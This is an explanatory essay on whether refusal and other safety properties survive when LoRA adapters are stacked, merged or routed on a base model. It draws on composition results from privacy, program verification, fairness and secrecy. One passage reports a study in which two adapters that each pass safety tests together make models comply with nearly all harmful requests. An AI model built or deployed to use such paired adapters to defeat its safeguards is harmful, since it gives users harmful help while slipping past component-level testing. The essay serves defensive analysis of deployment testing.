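# Whether Safety Properties Compose Across a Base Model and Its Adapters

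## What is running when adapters are added to a base model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute the next token from a prompt. Developers set these weights through training, which begins with a long stage called pretraining, when the network learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In later stages, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as those for help building a weapon.

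Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower body of text. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and a software company might fine-tune one on its own code. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each specialised version is a new model as large as the old one. An adapter is a cheaper alternative, a small set of trained weights that changes a base model's behaviour and that an operator can add or remove. The base model is the model before anyone adds an adapter. In a typical deployment it already refuses harmful requests, although researchers sometimes reserve the term "base model" for a model fresh from pretraining.

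Developers usually test the base model for safety before they release it, and a careful operator tests it again with each adapter. But the deployed system may run several adapters together in a combination nobody has tested. To judge whether the earlier tests support any claim about that combination, we first need to know what the combination is.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed what has become the commonest kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and each matrix W₀ turns an input vector x into an output W₀x. LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and learns a change to it:

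W = W₀ + sBA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀. The adapter's rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. Training then adjusts A and B but leaves W₀ unchanged.

The scale s is a fixed number that multiplies the whole change. Hu and colleagues set it to α/r, where α is a constant chosen by the person training the adapter. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a manual page for its widely used adapter library PEFT, also lists α/√r as an option. With α and r both at 16, s is 1 under the original rule and 4 under the alternative, so the same two matrices would change the model's weights four times as much.

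*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trained numbers, or 1/128 as many. The saving can be much larger across a whole model. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4 and cut the file for each specialised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then needed about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes. When adapters are this small, people accumulate many of them for one base model, and combining them is an obvious next step.

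Here Δ stands for the total change an adapter makes to the base weights, across all the matrices it touches, and W₀ stands for the whole base model. A base with one adapter is then W₀ + Δ₁. The same notation covers full fine-tuning. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) defines a "task vector" as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, which is a Δ without the low-rank restriction. Some adapter files contain more than B and A. PEFT also lets a trainer update bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), and Hugging Face cautions that a model trained this way will not produce the base model's outputs when the adapter is disabled.

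### Stacking, merging and routing

When an operator has one base model and two adapter files, one for medicine and one for code, the files alone do not determine what will run.

Stacking means loading both adapters at once, so each adapted layer computes W₀x + s₁B₁A₁x + s₂B₂A₂x. The weight changes add together while the model runs, and the operator can still switch either adapter off.

Merging means combining the changes into one set of weights before the model runs. In the simplest merge, the operator multiplies each change by a number, called its mixing weight, and adds the results to the base, giving W₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂. When both mixing weights are 1, this is the same as the stacked model, apart from rounding. Other merges produce a different model, and three methods are common.

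*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced task arithmetic, which treats weight changes as vectors that a developer can scale, add and subtract. Adding a vector gives the model a skill, and subtracting one can remove an unwanted behaviour such as producing toxic text.

TIES, from *TIES-Merging* (2023), sets the smallest of each adapter's weight changes to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the sign, plus or minus, with the larger total across the adapters. It averages the changes that have that sign and discards the rest.

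DARE, short for "drop and rescale", randomly deletes entries of each weight change and scales up the rest to compensate. Hugging Face's *Model merging* presents it as a way to prepare adapters for another merging method, such as TIES, by reducing the number of changes that might interfere with each other.

A single weight can show how much these methods differ. Suppose the medical adapter raises it by 0.4 and the code adapter lowers it by 0.1. For TIES, suppose also that both changes survive trimming and that the final multiplier, which *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) includes in its description of the method, is 1.

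| Method | Resulting change to the weight |
|---|---|
| Stacking, or a plain sum | +0.3 |
| Task arithmetic with both mixing weights at 0.5 | +0.15 |
| TIES | +0.4 |
| DARE with half the entries dropped, then a plain sum | 0, +0.8, −0.2 or +0.6, depending on chance |

The four DARE outcomes average 0.3, as the rescaling intends, but any one merged model gets only one of them.

These differences affect what the models can do. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) combined four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in several ways. The base model solved 70.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and 62.8% of those in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A plain sum of all four adapters reduced these scores to 60.3% and 44.5%. Task arithmetic on the same adapters, with every mixing weight at 0.5, gave 70.5% and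 56.1%. These scores measure capability, so they are not evidence about refusals. Some of the adapters also lowered scores when the researchers tested them alone, so combining them did not cause the whole drop. But the experiment is good evidence that a list of adapters does not identify a model. It also shows that adapters can contribute very unequally to a plain sum. By the usual measure of a matrix's size, the mathematics adapter's weight change was 16.6, while the other three were between 1.1 and 1.7.

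Merging adapters can also lose information when the software compresses the result. Two rank-16 adapters can add up to a change of rank 32. Hugging Face's PEFT library can keep the sum exactly by joining the adapters' thin matrices end to end, which makes the merged adapter larger. By default, though, it compresses the result to the largest rank among the input adapters. Here that is rank 16, so the merged adapter is usually an approximation of the sum.

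Routing means choosing or weighting adapters separately for each request or token. In the simplest kind, a label on the request names the adapter to use. PEFT also includes a method called Arrow, which computes one characteristic direction for each adapter from its weights. It compares the model's internal representation of the current token with those directions and mixes the outputs of the best matches (three by default). Under Arrow, the mixing weights can change from one token to the next, so no fixed W describes the running model, and PEFT cannot merge an Arrow router into the base weights. The router also determines whether a harmful request goes to an adapter that makes the model more likely to refuse or one that makes it less likely.

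### How operators load several adapters today

Current software makes this easy. vLLM is an open-source system for serving language models to many users at once, and its *LoRA Adapters* describes how an operator can attach a set of adapters to one base model when the server starts. The server then lists each adapter as though it were a separate model. A customer's program selects an adapter by giving its name in place of a model's name, and requests for different adapters can run at the same time.

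If the operator turns on a particular setting, vLLM can load and unload adapters while it runs, and it can replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name. An optional plugin fetches an adapter from a local folder or an online repository when it is first requested. The developers warn that loading adapters at runtime is a security risk outside an isolated and fully trusted environment. Runtime loading is also a problem for testing, because a test report that refers to an adapter by name may describe weights that the server no longer holds. Operators can also restrict adapters to certain parts of the network to tune performance. The server then runs the base plus only part of Δ₁, which is a different model from one tested with all of Δ₁.

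vLLM appears from its manual to be mainly a tool for routing. According to a passage on models that accept sound or images, it currently allows one LoRA per prompt, and if a prompt calls for two default adapters, neither is applied. Stacking is simpler in PEFT. According to Hugging Face's *Tuners*, the command that activates adapters accepts one name or a list of names, and the command that merges adapters into the base merges every active adapter by default. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes two commands in Transformers, the company's library for running the models themselves. One activates a chosen adapter and disables the others, and the other enables all the attached adapters at once. An operator can therefore turn a tested model into an untested one by changing one line of code. Merging adapters with one another also produces a single adapter with its own name,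 which an operator could then serve like any other.

So a statement about what is running has to specify the exact version of the base, the adapters, their mixing weights, the merge method, the numerical precision and the prompt format, which together make up a configuration. Precision matters because operators often load the base in a compressed 8-bit or 4-bit form to save memory, which slightly alters W₀.

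### What a passing result is about

An adapter is a set of changes to a base model's weights, and it has no behaviour until someone adds it to a base model. A saved adapter leaves out the base and records the name of the one to load. "This adapter passed its safety tests" therefore means that a particular base passed them with the adapter added. The result does not automatically carry over to another base, including a different version of the same one.

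Whether a model passes a safety test usually depends on its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in the test with which it complies. A model that complies with 6 out of 200 requests has an attack success rate of 3%, and someone has to decide whether that is low enough. The rate also depends heavily on how the tester chose the requests. A static test uses a fixed set of prompts. It takes little effort, is repeatable, and allows a fair comparison between two models, but it covers only the prompts in the set. In an adaptive test, the tester searches for prompts that make a particular model fail, for example by repeatedly rewording a refused request until the model complies. An adaptive test is usually much more demanding, and it is tied more closely to the model under test, because someone testing W₀ + Δ₁ searches for the weak points of that specific combination.

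With these terms in place, the inference that an operator makes when relying on component tests looks like this:

1. W₀ passed.
2. W₀ + Δ₁ passed.
3. W₀ + Δ₂ passed.
4. Therefore, W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ is safe.

The premises are about models that testers ran, but the conclusion is about a combined model that nobody has run. Passing the tests also does not prove that a model is safe, but that is true of every model, with or without adapters. To set that problem aside and isolate the difficulty with combinations, we can weaken the conclusion to "W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ would pass the same tests". Even this does not follow logically from the premises. Inferring it also requires either a fact about how networks respond to summed weight changes or a body of experience with similar combinations.

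The theory of model merging gives one reason for optimism. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) explain that models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay close together in a region where the loss, the error that training reduces, is low throughout. They also state that the loss of the average of two such models, θ₁ and θ₂, can exceed the mean of their two losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. For two adapters on one base, θ₁ − θ₂ equals Δ₁ − Δ₂, so the bound is tight if the weight changes are small and L is not too large.

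This bound holds for the average of W₀ + Δ₁ and W₀ + Δ₂, which is W₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂ and applies each adapter at half strength. It does not cover the stacked model, W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂, which applies both at full strength and is twice as far from the base. The bound also concerns loss averaged over a dataset, so a model could keep a low average loss on medical questions and code while its answers to a few harmful requests changed completely.

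## What does it mean for a safety property to compose?

Component tests can provide evidence about an untested combination, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on what an operator wants it to support. People who say that a safety property "composes" may be making any of three claims, and one can be true where another is false.

Let R(W) be the risk of a model with weights W, such as its attack success rate on a fixed set of harmful requests. Suppose the operator accepts any model whose risk is at most some threshold t.

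Preservation is the claim that safe parts give a safe whole, meaning that if R(W₀), R(W₀ + Δ₁) and R(W₀ + Δ₂) are all at most t, then R(W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) is also at most t. An operator who loads two approved adapters together without further testing is relying on preservation.

Bounded loss is the claim that the whole's risk is at most a stated function of the parts' risks. For example, suppose that a server routes each request in a 200-request test to one of two adapters, and that the model with a given adapter always gives the same answer to the same request. If the model complies with 6 of the requests under each adapter, the routed system can comply with at most 12, because every harmful answer it gives already appeared when the adapters were tested separately. It reaches 12 only if the two sets of six do not overlap and the router sends each of those requests to the adapter that fails on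 it. The routed system's rate on that test therefore cannot exceed 6%, but it can exceed a 3% limit that each adapter meets. This bound does not extend to stacking, because a stacked model can give answers that neither single-adapter model gave.

Predictability means that someone with evidence about the parts can estimate the risk of the whole, with an error of known size. The estimated risk may be high, but an engineer who can foresee that a combination will fail can decline to deploy it, which is often all that safety requires.

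Preservation is a strict form of bounded loss in which the bound never exceeds t as long as the parts stay below t. Other bounds can be true but useless, such as a bound of 100% on an attack success rate. Predictability is different because it can hold even when preservation fails.

### A refusal threshold

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model computes a refusal score for each harmful request and refuses whenever the score is above 0. The base model's score for one request is 1.0, and each of two adapters subtracts 0.6.

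| Model | Refusal score | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| W₀ | 1.0 | Refuses |
| W₀ + Δ₁ | 0.4 | Refuses |
| W₀ + Δ₂ | 0.4 | Refuses |
| W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ | −0.2 | Complies |

Preservation fails here, even though each adapter has the same effect with or without the other. Each uses up a little more than half of the base model's margin (the distance between its score and the threshold), so together they exceed it.

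Suppose each adapter in a second pair subtracts 0.3. Each alone leaves a score of 0.7, and together they leave 0.4, so the combined model still refuses. A tester who recorded only "pass" or "fail" for the base model and each adapter alone would have three passes for either pair, and could not tell from that record which pair is dangerous when combined.

If the adapters' effects add, a tester who recorded the scores could tell the two pairs apart. The predicted score for a combination is the sum of the two single-adapter scores minus the base score. That is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.2 for the first pair and 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.4 for the second. So predictability holds for both pairs, but only for a tester who has those scores.

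The proviso matters because there are reasons to expect that effects inside a neural network will often not add. If the first pair actually scored −1.5 together, the prediction would be wrong by 1.3. That difference is the interaction, the part of a combination's behaviour that the sum of its adapters' separate effects does not explain. Measuring it requires testing the combination at least once.

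An attack success rate discards most of this information too. A real model would have a different score for each request, and the rate records only the share of scores below the threshold. Suppose a test has 200 requests, and the base model scores 1.0 on half of them and 2.0 on the other half. With the first pair of adapters, the attack success rate is 0% for the base model, 0% with either adapter alone, and 50% with both, so the rates are far from additive even though the scores add exactly.

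The example also suggests a way to restore preservation. Suppose an approved adapter may lower any refusal score by at most 0.4, and the base scores at least 1.0 on every request in the test. If effects add, any two approved adapters leave a score of at least 0.2, but three could lower it to −0.2. A stricter test of the parts can therefore support a claim about the combined model, but the claim has to state how many adapters it covers.

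### Privacy and program safety

Computer scientists have studied composition for decades, and for some properties they have proofs.

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomised computation can reveal about any one person in a dataset. A computation has a privacy loss of at most ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. If an agency publishes two results from the same data, with losses of at most ε₁ and ε₂ and fresh random noise each time, the factors multiply to e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the losses add. Two releases with a loss of 0.5 each have a combined loss of 1.0, which raises the allowed factor from about 1.65 for one release to about 2.72 for both.

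In this example, the loss is bounded but the property is not preserved. If the agency's limit is 0.5, each release is acceptable and the pair is not, but the agency knows in advance how bad the pair can be and can plan for it. This result does not justify adding up a "safety loss" for each adapter, because it depends on two conditions that adapter tests don't meet. First, the privacy definition covers every possible dataset and output, while no set of test prompts is that complete. Second, the two computations run separately, so neither changes how the other works.

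Programs offer a second model. Here "safety" has a technical sense: a safety property states that some bad event, such as a division by zero, never happens during a run. The main tool for proving such properties of a combined system is the assume-guarantee rule, which in its simplest form has two premises:

1. Component M₁ has property P whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A.
2. Component M₂ satisfies A, whatever its surroundings do.
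3. Therefore, M₁ and M₂ running together have property P.

*End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works through a realistic example, a program that stores data in a table of ten slots. One module, written in C, manages the table. Another, written in a small language modelled on Rust, chooses a slot by dividing a number by the table's size and taking the remainder. The second module is safe only if the size it receives is not zero. The first is safe only if the slot number it gets back is smaller than the table's size, since otherwise it would read memory outside the table. Each module guarantees what the other assumes. Wu and colleagues verified the two modules separately, then gave a computer-checked proof that the linked program is safe.

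In that program each module depends on the other, so the simple rule does not quite fit, and the argument can look circular. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the usual solution, which is to prove that no component is ever the first to violate the property. If outside inputs cannot violate it either, there is no first violation, and so there is no violation.

The components must also be compatible. *Global Types for Open Systems* (Barbanera, de'Liguoro and Hennicker, 2018) proves that connecting two message-passing systems with compatible interfaces preserves freedom from three kinds of failure, including deadlock, where every part is waiting for a message and none is on its way. Interfaces are compatible, roughly, when each side can receive whatever the other can send. Suitable assumptions can be hard to find. *Algorithms for Synthesizing Priorities in Component-based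 Systems* (Cheng, Bensalem and colleagues, 2011) uses machine learning on automata to find them automatically.

An operator would have difficulty applying this to adapters because adapters have no interface. Wu and colleagues' modules affect each other through function calls and the values that pass between them, and a programmer can write down conditions on those values. Two stacked adapters have no such boundary between them, since each changes the internal representations that the other operates on.

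The rule still helps show what a component test establishes. When a tester approves W₀ + Δ₁, the first adapter's "surroundings" are only the base weights, so the test supports premise 1 only for the assumption that the rest of the model is exactly W₀. Adding Δ₂ makes that assumption false. To apply the rule, someone would need a weaker assumption that many other adapters could satisfy and a tester could check. Such an assumption would amount to a contract for adapters.

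### Fairness and secrecy

For other properties, there are proofs that composition can fail. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives such a proof for individual fairness, which requires an algorithm to treat similar people similarly. Each task has a measure of how different two people are, and their probabilities of getting a positive outcome from the algorithm may differ by no more than that measure.

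They then imagine a web page with space for one advertisement and two advertisers who want it, one offering jobs and the other household goods. The numbers in this example are invented, but they follow the proof. Two people, Ursula and Victor, are equally qualified for the job, so fairness requires the job advertiser to bid for them with equal probability, and it bids for each with probability 0.8. They differ in how likely they are to buy household goods, so the other advertiser fairly bids for Ursula with probability 0.7 and for Victor with probability 0.2. If both advertisers bid, the household goods advertiser wins the space.

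Ursula then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and Victor sees it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two equally qualified people have very different chances of seeing it, though each advertiser was fair by its own standard. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with nontrivial measures of difference, there are algorithms that are fair in isolation but unfair in competition, whatever rule decides between the tasks.

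Two features of the example bear on adapters. First, anyone who knew the four bidding probabilities and the rule for ties could have calculated 0.24 and 0.64 in advance, but knowing only that both advertisers had passed a fairness audit would not have been enough. Second, the unfairness comes partly from the method of combination. Dwork and Ilvento show that a different method preserves fairness without changing either advertiser. The page first picks an advertiser at random, regardless of who the person is, and only that advertiser then decides whether to bid. If the page picks each advertiser half the time, Ursula and Victor both see the job advertisement with probability 0.4, although the space is left empty more often.

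They also show that carefully combining components that look unfair can produce a fair system, so they warn against judging a system fair or unfair from tests of its components alone. The same caution applies to an adapter that fails its test. An operator might combine it with another adapter that restores refusals, and testing each one separately would not settle whether the pair is safe.

Secrecy can fail to compose in a less obvious way. Noninterference requires that a system's secret inputs make no difference to its public outputs, so deleting all the secret inputs would leave the public outputs unchanged. That definition suits systems that behave the same way every time. For systems with an element of chance, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) uses a related requirement called deducibility security, under which whatever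 a public user observes must be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

Suppose two components, A and B, exchange secret messages at random times, and A also receives secret messages from outside users. At an agreed moment, each publicly reports whether it has handled an odd or an even number of messages. On its own, A reveals nothing about its secret inputs, because it also sends a random number of messages, so "odd" is consistent with any number of inputs, including none. The same is true of B.

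When A and B are connected, each receives every message the other sends. Both count all the traffic between them, but only A counts the messages from outside users. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", the public can compare the two announcements, whose random parts now cancel, and work out that at least one secret message arrived from outside. Neither component has changed, and each would still pass any test of it alone.

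McCullough was among the first to work on this problem, in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits him with showing that noninterference does not compose and with proposing a replacement, restrictiveness. Brackin and colleagues, including McCullough, sketch a proof that restrictive components always form a restrictive system. Like the limit of 0.4 in the threshold example, restrictiveness places a stricter requirement on each component so that the property is preserved when the components are combined.

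Whether secrecy survives also depends on how the parts connect. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compares three arrangements. In a product, two systems run side by side. In a cascade, one system's output becomes the other's input. In feedback, the second system's output also returns to the first. The security properties he studies all survive a product and generally survive a cascade, but several can fail under feedback. The strongest, separability, survives all three, but it requires that public events never influence secret ones, which rules out some useful systems. Later work has not removed the need for such restrictions. According to *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (2025), only some noninterference properties compose, and only for certain ways of combining processes.

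McLean also explains why the theorems about program safety do not cover secrecy. Those theorems concern properties that we can check in a record of a single run, such as whether the program divided by zero. No single run can show that a system keeps secrets, because secrecy depends on what else the system could have done. McLean cites the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport for another example, a system's average response time over all its possible runs, which is not a property of any one run either.

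An attack success rate is an average of this sort. A single run could refute the claim "The model never complies with a harmful request", so in principle it is the same kind of claim as "The program never divides by zero". But "The model complies with at most 3% of harmful requests" is a claim about many runs together. Developers of language models can usually offer only this second kind of claim, so they could not simply apply the theorems for program safety, even if adapters had clean interfaces.

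### A theorem about AI systems and a counterexample with adapters

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an AI system as a set of capabilities, together with rules for which capabilities jointly produce others. To find out what a system can do, we start with the capabilities it has, apply every rule whose requirements are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. The system is safe if the result contains no forbidden capability.

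Spera proves that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. His smallest counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but a system with both is not. We might think of u₁ as reading a company's customer records, u₂ as sending messages to outsiders, and f as leaking the records.

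The proof is a few lines long. Spera writes that the failure is "not a new mathematical observation" and points to earlier versions in logic and computer security, where people have long studied how an intruder can combine harmless privileges into a dangerous one. He presents his contribution as applying this observation to AI systems built from tools and agents, and as providing methods for checking those systems.

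He goes further than his example allows when he claims that better component design cannot repair the failure. In the three-capability case, forbidding every component from having u₁ repairs it completely, because components without u₁ cannot reach f in any combination, although this also means that nobody can read the customer records. The counterexample shows only that the weaker requirement, that each component be unable to reach f by itself, does not guarantee that a combination of them cannot reach it.

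Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, in which AI systems used several software tools, and found that 42.6% of the tasks contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that rules of the form "u₁ and u₂ produce f" are common in such systems, but it doesn't show how often f is something forbidden. Spera, who works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the methods, states that the data do not record any safety incident.

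The theorem applies to adapters only by analogy. In Spera's model, combining two systems pools their capabilities, and a capability once present never disappears, so removing something from a safe system always leaves a safe system. With adapters, however, adding two weight changes can cancel a behaviour that either would have produced alone, and removing an adapter that strengthened a model's refusals can make a safe configuration unsafe.

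A neural network also contains nothing that corresponds to the list of rules. Spera proves that anyone who has the full list can check a combination exactly, by looking for a minimal unsafe set of capabilities in that combination. The danger of combining u₁ and u₂ is obvious when the rule is written down, but an operator who has only two adapter files has no such rule to consult.

So evidence about adapters has to come from experiments on adapters. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) reports a pair of adapters for each of three open models. Either adapter alone left compliance with harmful requests near the base model's rate. With both adapters, the models complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in a standard test according to one automated judge, and 80% to 91% according to another.

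This refutes preservation as a general rule for stacked adapters. A base model and two adapters can each pass on the usual measure with rates near zero, while the combination has a very high rate and fails almost completely. The threshold example has the same pattern. But we cannot tell from the rates alone whether the adapters' effects added up or interacted, so we do not know whether a tester who recorded more than compliance could have predicted the failure.

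Ding set out to show that two adapters can each be safe alone but unsafe together, so the results don't measure how often this happens with ordinary adapters. How much this matters depends on who supplies the adapters. An operator who downloads them from strangers has reason to worry even if such pairs are rare, because an attacker needs only one that works. If an operator's own staff trained one adapter on clinical notes and another on code, the operator mostly needs to know how often such pairs go wrong by accident, which requires measurements on adapters that nobody designed to fail.

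## Why do adapters affect one another?

Compliance rates could not show whether the effects of Ding's paired adapters were additive. A tester has to measure the interaction between the adapters to find out.

Let f(W) be any measurement of a model with weights W, such as its refusal score on one request. The interaction between two adapters is

I = f(W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) − f(W₀ + Δ₁) − f(W₀ + Δ₂) + f(W₀)

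This is the pair's actual result minus the additive prediction from the refusal-threshold example, so the effects add if I is 0.

The value of I depends on what f measures. For the pair that failed in that example, I is 0 when f is the refusal score, but 1 when f scores compliance as 1 and refusal as 0.

### Multiplication between layers

In a model with a single weight, y = wx, adapters don't interact, because raising w by 0.5 has the same effect whether or not another adapter has already raised it. With a second layer, they can. Suppose y = w₂w₁x, with x and both weights equal to 1, so that the output is 1. One adapter raises w₁ by 0.5 and another raises w₂ by 0.5. Either alone gives an output of 1.5, so adding their effects predicts 2 for the pair. The actual output is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The extra 0.25 is the interaction, and it arises because the larger w₂ multiplies the first adapter's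 change as well as the original signal.

A language model has dozens of layers, so a change that one adapter makes in an early layer passes through every later layer that another adapter has altered. Adapters can also interact within a layer. Attention determines how much the current token draws on each earlier one by multiplying a "query" vector for the current token by a "key" vector for the earlier token. If one adapter changes the queries and another changes the keys, the model multiplies their changes together.

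We can approximate the interaction for any smooth f. Treat all the model's weights as one long vector and expand f around W₀ to second order:

f(W₀ + Δ) ≈ f(W₀) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g lists how fast f changes with each weight. H, called the Hessian, records how the slope for each weight changes as any other weight moves. If we substitute this into the four terms of I, everything that involves only the base or only one adapter cancels, leaving

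I ≈ Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

*Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (Li, Xiang and Guo, 2026) arrives at the same term and describes it as the entire penalty, to second order, of adding two adapters. In the two-layer example, the entry of H that links w₁ to w₂ is 1, so the formula gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. This value is exact because the output has no higher-order terms.

The formula gives some reason to expect small adapters to interact weakly. If we halve both weight changes in the example, each separate effect halves but the interaction falls by three quarters, to 0.0625. When the changes are small enough, f is nearly linear in them and the interaction almost disappears. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this near-linear behaviour in LoRA to build an ensemble of small adapters for a language model. But the number of pairs grows quickly as an operator adds adapters.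 Ten adapters have 45 pairwise interactions, which can add up to a large effect even if each one is small.

The approximation can also miss an interaction completely. Many networks pass intermediate values through ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose an intermediate value is −1 and each of two adapters adds 0.6 to it. With either adapter alone, the value is −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0, the same as for the base model. With both adapters, the value is 0.2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The interaction is therefore 0.2, but the second-order formula predicts 0 because ReLU is flat around −1.

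This case is harder to test than the refusal threshold, where recording the scores revealed how much margin each adapter used. The threshold here is inside the network, and each single-adapter model would have the same final scores as the base model. Many current language models use smoother functions than ReLU, which makes the change less abrupt, but a value that barely affects the output can still start to matter when two adapters shift it in the same direction.

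### Overlapping and orthogonal weight changes

Within one layer, an adapter BA uses A to project an input x onto r directions, then uses B to turn the r resulting values into a change in the layer's output. So A determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and B determines which output directions it can change. Two adapters can overlap in the inputs they respond to or in the output directions they can change.

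If A₁x is 0, the first adapter does nothing to that input in that layer. Some evidence suggests that adapters trained on narrow material are fairly inactive on other inputs. *LoRAtorio* (Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki, 2025) found that, with adapters for image generators, outputs stayed closer to the base model's when a prompt fell outside an adapter's training domain. If language adapters behave the same way, a medical adapter and a code adapter would seldom both be strongly active on an ordinary request, though a request for malware that targets medical devices might activate both.

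When two adapters change the same output directions, their changes can reinforce or cancel each other. Researchers who merge adapters usually call the resulting loss of skill "interference", which differs from an interaction in the sense used here. If one adapter raises the single weight in y = wx by 0.5 and the other lowers it by 0.5, their effects cancel. But the interaction is 0, so a tester who had measured each adapter's effect separately could have predicted the result exactly.

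A popular remedy is to make the adapters' weight changes orthogonal, which means that the products of their matching entries sum to 0. *LoRI* (2025) presents a kind of adapter whose weight changes are approximately orthogonal, with high probability, in large models, and concludes that the expected interference between such adapters is negligible.

In the two-layer example, the adapters interact even though their changes to (w₁, w₂), which are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), are orthogonal. If both adapters raise w₁ instead, their changes are identical, yet the output is 2.0, as adding their effects predicts. To second order, adapters don't interact when Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂ is 0, whereas ordinary orthogonality makes Δ₁ᵀΔ₂ equal to 0. Merging methods that project out shared directions have the same problem unless they use H, or something like it, to choose those directions.

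*Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) proposes a stricter condition within a layer, that every entry of the matrix product Δ₁ᵀΔ₂ is 0. It argues that adapters meeting this condition will not "interfere multiplicatively" through an activation function. The argument covers the terms that contain this product, but an activation function usually acts on each entry of the output separately, which creates other terms. Suppose the layer's output is (0, 0) and the adapters change it by (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. If the activation function squares each entry, either adapter alone gives (1, 1). Adding these effects predicts (2, 2), but the two adapters together give (4, 0).

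We can avoid even that problem by never letting two adapters change the same entry. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this on an image generator in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*. They trained 30 adapters, each for one concept, and combined them in all 435 possible pairs, with four images per pair. The first of their three methods added the adapters directly. The second kept a random half of each adapter's output entries, chosen independently for each adapter, and doubled them. The third did the same but chose halves that never overlapped. Comparing the last two methods isolates the effect of orthogonality.

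Preventing overlap between the adapters made almost no difference. Five people judged which image better represented both concepts, and their majority vote favoured the non-overlapping method in 52.7% of cases, which is close to chance. They preferred direct addition to the non-overlapping method in 81.3% of cases, probably because discarding half the entries made the images worse. These adapters may have interfered little within each layer to begin with, or later layers may have mixed their effects anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way it undermines the idea that orthogonality is enough for two adapters to combine well.

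Nearly orthogonal adapters can combine well. In audio-video work by Li and colleagues, one adapter made a generator produce its output in short chunks, and the other reduced the number of processing steps from 50 to 4. The two adapters responded to overlapping inputs but changed nearly orthogonal output directions. When added together without joint training, they kept image quality close to the original model's. The combination beat one sequentially trained alternative on most measures in the main test, but trailed another on matching lips to speech.

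Orthogonality may not fully explain why the adapters had little effect on each other. The weight changes were only 0.15% and 0.28% of the size of the matrices they altered, and small changes interact little whatever their directions. The adapters were also meant for very different tasks. Two adapters that both shift a model's willingness to comply would be much harder to combine without interference.

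### Adding factors instead of products

Merging software can create a further problem. The correct sum of two LoRA adapters is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Some merging methods add the factors first and multiply afterwards, which gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms belong to neither adapter. In B₂A₁, inputs that the first adapter responds to trigger the second adapter's output changes. If the first adapter is medical and the second is for code, clinical wording could trigger part of what the code adapter learned.

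An example with single numbers in place of matrices shows the size of the error. The first adapter is written differently in each of the two rows below, while the second stays the same, with B₂ = 3 and A₂ = −1.

| First adapter | Its product | Correct sum | Sum of factors, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ = 1, A₁ = 2 | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| B₁ = 2, A₁ = 1 | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 5 × 0 = 0 |

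When the first adapter runs alone, it has the same effect on the base model in both rows, because only the product of its factors matters. But the factor sum changes from 4 to 0. More generally, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) state in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* that for any invertible matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A give the same product as B and A. The version that training produces depends on accidents such as the random starting values and the order of the data.

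Two adapter files can turn a base model into exactly the same model, yet produce different models when each is merged with the same third adapter by adding factors. No behavioural test of the components could distinguish the two files, so a tester would have to examine the factors themselves.

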